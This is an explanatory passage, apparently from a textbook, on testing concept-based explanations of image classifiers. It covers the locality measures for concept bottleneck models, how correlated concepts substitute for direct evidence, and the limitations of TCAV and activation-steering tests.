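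Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, avoided gradient maps and measured how predictions change when the picture changes. A concept region is the part of an input that suffices to tell whether the concept is present, and they call reliance on this part alone "locality". They propose three measures:

- Leakage is the largest change in a concept prediction that a search can cause by altering only pixels outside the concept region, however unnatural the result.
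- The intervention measure compares an image with real images that have the same label for the concept, and takes the largest difference in the concept prediction.
- Masking hides the concept's own region, then the regions of unrelated concepts, and compares the average changes in the prediction.

The drawings used to measure leakage had a triangle or a square at each position, and the shape at one position gave no clue to the others. Networks that identified every shape correctly still had leakage of at least 0.4 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and networks with seven layers had leakage above 0.9. This is a harsh test, because a search for the worst possible change can fool many image networks. The results don't show that the networks used neighbouring shapes in ordinary drawings.

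The intervention measure uses realistic images, but it doesn't keep the concept region the same. Two white tails can differ in size, angle and lighting, which may explain a difference in score. The measure fell on the drawings and on both collections of photographs when the training images covered more combinations of concepts.

They applied masking to the bird photographs and to a collection of everyday scenes, in which the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. They also tested two newer designs. CEM represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number, and ProbCBM adds an estimate of uncertainty.

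| Model | Birds, own region hidden | Birds, other regions hidden | Scenes, own region hidden | Scenes, other regions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

For the standard model, hiding the relevant part of a bird changed the prediction only slightly more than hiding an unrelated part. When the researchers covered the tail in one photograph, the prediction for tail colour stayed the same. In the everyday scenes, a concept's own region mattered about one and a half times as much as other regions. The labels may explain the difference, since each scene has its own list of objects.

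Raman and colleagues' figures for birds don't support their view that the newer designs are promising, because the predictions barely changed whichever part was hidden. A tail prediction that barely changes is no more specific to the tail than one that changes whichever part is hidden. The result for ProbCBM on scenes is more encouraging, because the concept's own region had three times the effect of the others.

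Some of these changes may come from the black patches rather than the loss of evidence. The researchers repeated the bird test with average values instead of black and got similar results, so the colour is an unlikely cause, but the unnatural patches themselves could still be one. The filler is a less likely explanation when covering the tail changes nothing, unless the tail was already black.

### How correlated concepts replace the evidence

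Raman and colleagues also prove that correlated concepts allow a network to do without the concept region. Suppose a network already predicts some attributes perfectly, such as the colours of the head and back. Call an attribute value a clue if, whenever it occurs, tail colour has a particular value with probability at least 1 − α. If there are s clues, and each occurs in at least a share β of the images, then some predictor that ignores the tail has an error of at most

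α + (1 − β)ˢ

With ten clues that each occur in 30 per cent of images and are 95 per cent reliable, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.08. The second term is the chance that an image contains none of the clues if they occur independently, but attributes are often correlated. If the ten clues always occurred together, 70 per cent of images would contain none of them, the same as with a single clue.

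The bird labels are an extreme case because a network that recognises the species can predict all 112 of them without error, as with the crows' black wings.

Inferring a concept from correlated evidence elsewhere in the image is arguably not a fault. A birdwatcher who sees only a bald eagle's head knows that its tail is white, and a model that makes the same inference will usually be right, which is an advantage for someone who just wants the most probable tail colour. Raman and colleagues respond that relying on such evidence makes predictions less robust to changes elsewhere in the image, and that concept scores then no longer give a trustworthy explanation of the output.

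How much robustness matters depends on where people use the model. A model trained only on North American birds might predict a white tail for every Brahminy kite in India, but would do well in North America. The objection about explanation is harder to answer for a bottleneck model. Such a model is supposed to predict "bald eagle" partly because the tail is white. If it inferred the white tail from recognising an eagle, the explanation is circular. A radiologist could similarly mistake the score for "bone spur" for a separate finding when it partly repeats the predicted severity.

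Renaming the score would remove some of the confusion. If it were called "belongs to a species with a white tail", which is what a model learns from the bird labels, a LIME map that marks the head would be unsurprising. The map faithfully explained a score that had the wrong name.

### Does the output use the concept?

Even a well-aligned concept score may have no effect on the output. As the two zebra networks showed, input maps can't settle this, so the engineer has to test the later layers directly. TCAV does so with the slope of the output along the concept activation vector v,

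S(x) = ∇r(h(x)) · v

where r is the part of the network after the layer, and ∇r is the list of rates at which its output changes with each of the layer's activations h(x). The TCAV score is the share of a class's images with a positive slope.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks where they could estimate how much each concept mattered. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched these results. In a related study, 50 people looked at gradient-based maps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

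That is good evidence for TCAV when the concepts are as distinct as a caption and a picture, but TCAV is less reliable when they overlap. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise striped triangles from drawings in which only triangles could be red. TCAV gave "red" a high score, although colour was irrelevant to the class. The network recognised every striped triangle in the test images, so the researchers think it probably didn't use redness. Perfect accuracy doesn't quite rule this out, because red could raise the output without being necessary. Comparing the outputs for a red striped triangle and an otherwise identical green one would show whether it does.

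TCAV also ignores the size of the slope, so a concept that raises the output by a negligible amount for every image scores 1, the same as a concept that dominates the decision. The result can also depend on the layer. In a network trained on the drawings, the probes for shapes were more than 93 per cent accurate in every layer, yet "cross" appeared to count towards one class in one layer and against it in the next. For 14 per cent of the class and concept pairs tested in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, the effect in at least a quarter of the layers differed in direction from the effect in the rest. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that moving towards "dog" raised the probability of dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time in the layer they studied, but had no clear effect in several late layers.

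Plausible TCAV scores don't show that the probes are sound. Nicolson and colleagues applied TCAV to a melanoma classifier. Irregular features of a mole had high scores for "malignant", as a doctor would expect, and the scores were consistent across layers. But when the negative examples were random images, the probes for these features were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when the negatives were images without the feature, but the most similar vectors were then often those for the regular and irregular versions of the same feature, possibly because they shared negative examples. The researchers concluded that neither set of probes gave meaningful scores.

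Instead of measuring a slope, the engineer can change the activations and run the rest of the network again:

change in output = r(h(x) + γv) − r(h(x))

where γ sets the size of the step. This gives the size of the effect as well as its direction. In a bottleneck model the engineer can simply overwrite the concept's neuron, as the radiologist does with a mistaken bone spur. That shows whether the output uses the number, though not whether the number measures bone spurs.

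A large step may produce activations that no real image would cause, just as masking can produce unrealistic images. Nicolson and colleagues kept their steps small relative to the typical size of a layer's activations. They added the "striped" vector in one layer of a ResNet-50 and compared the resulting change in the next layer with the change from adding the next layer's own "striped" vector. The two changes were more alike than changes made with random vectors, but not the same. They could not make the changes match even by searching for the best vector in the later layer. An effect found in one layer is therefore evidence about the concept as that layer represents it.

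The direction v also limits what the test can show. If v still combines white heads with white tails, adding it changes both, and either could raise the output for "bald eagle". The engineer should therefore take v from the probe retrained on kites and white-tailed eagles, and compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same length. If the output doesn't change, the model may still use tail colour along a direction that the probe missed.
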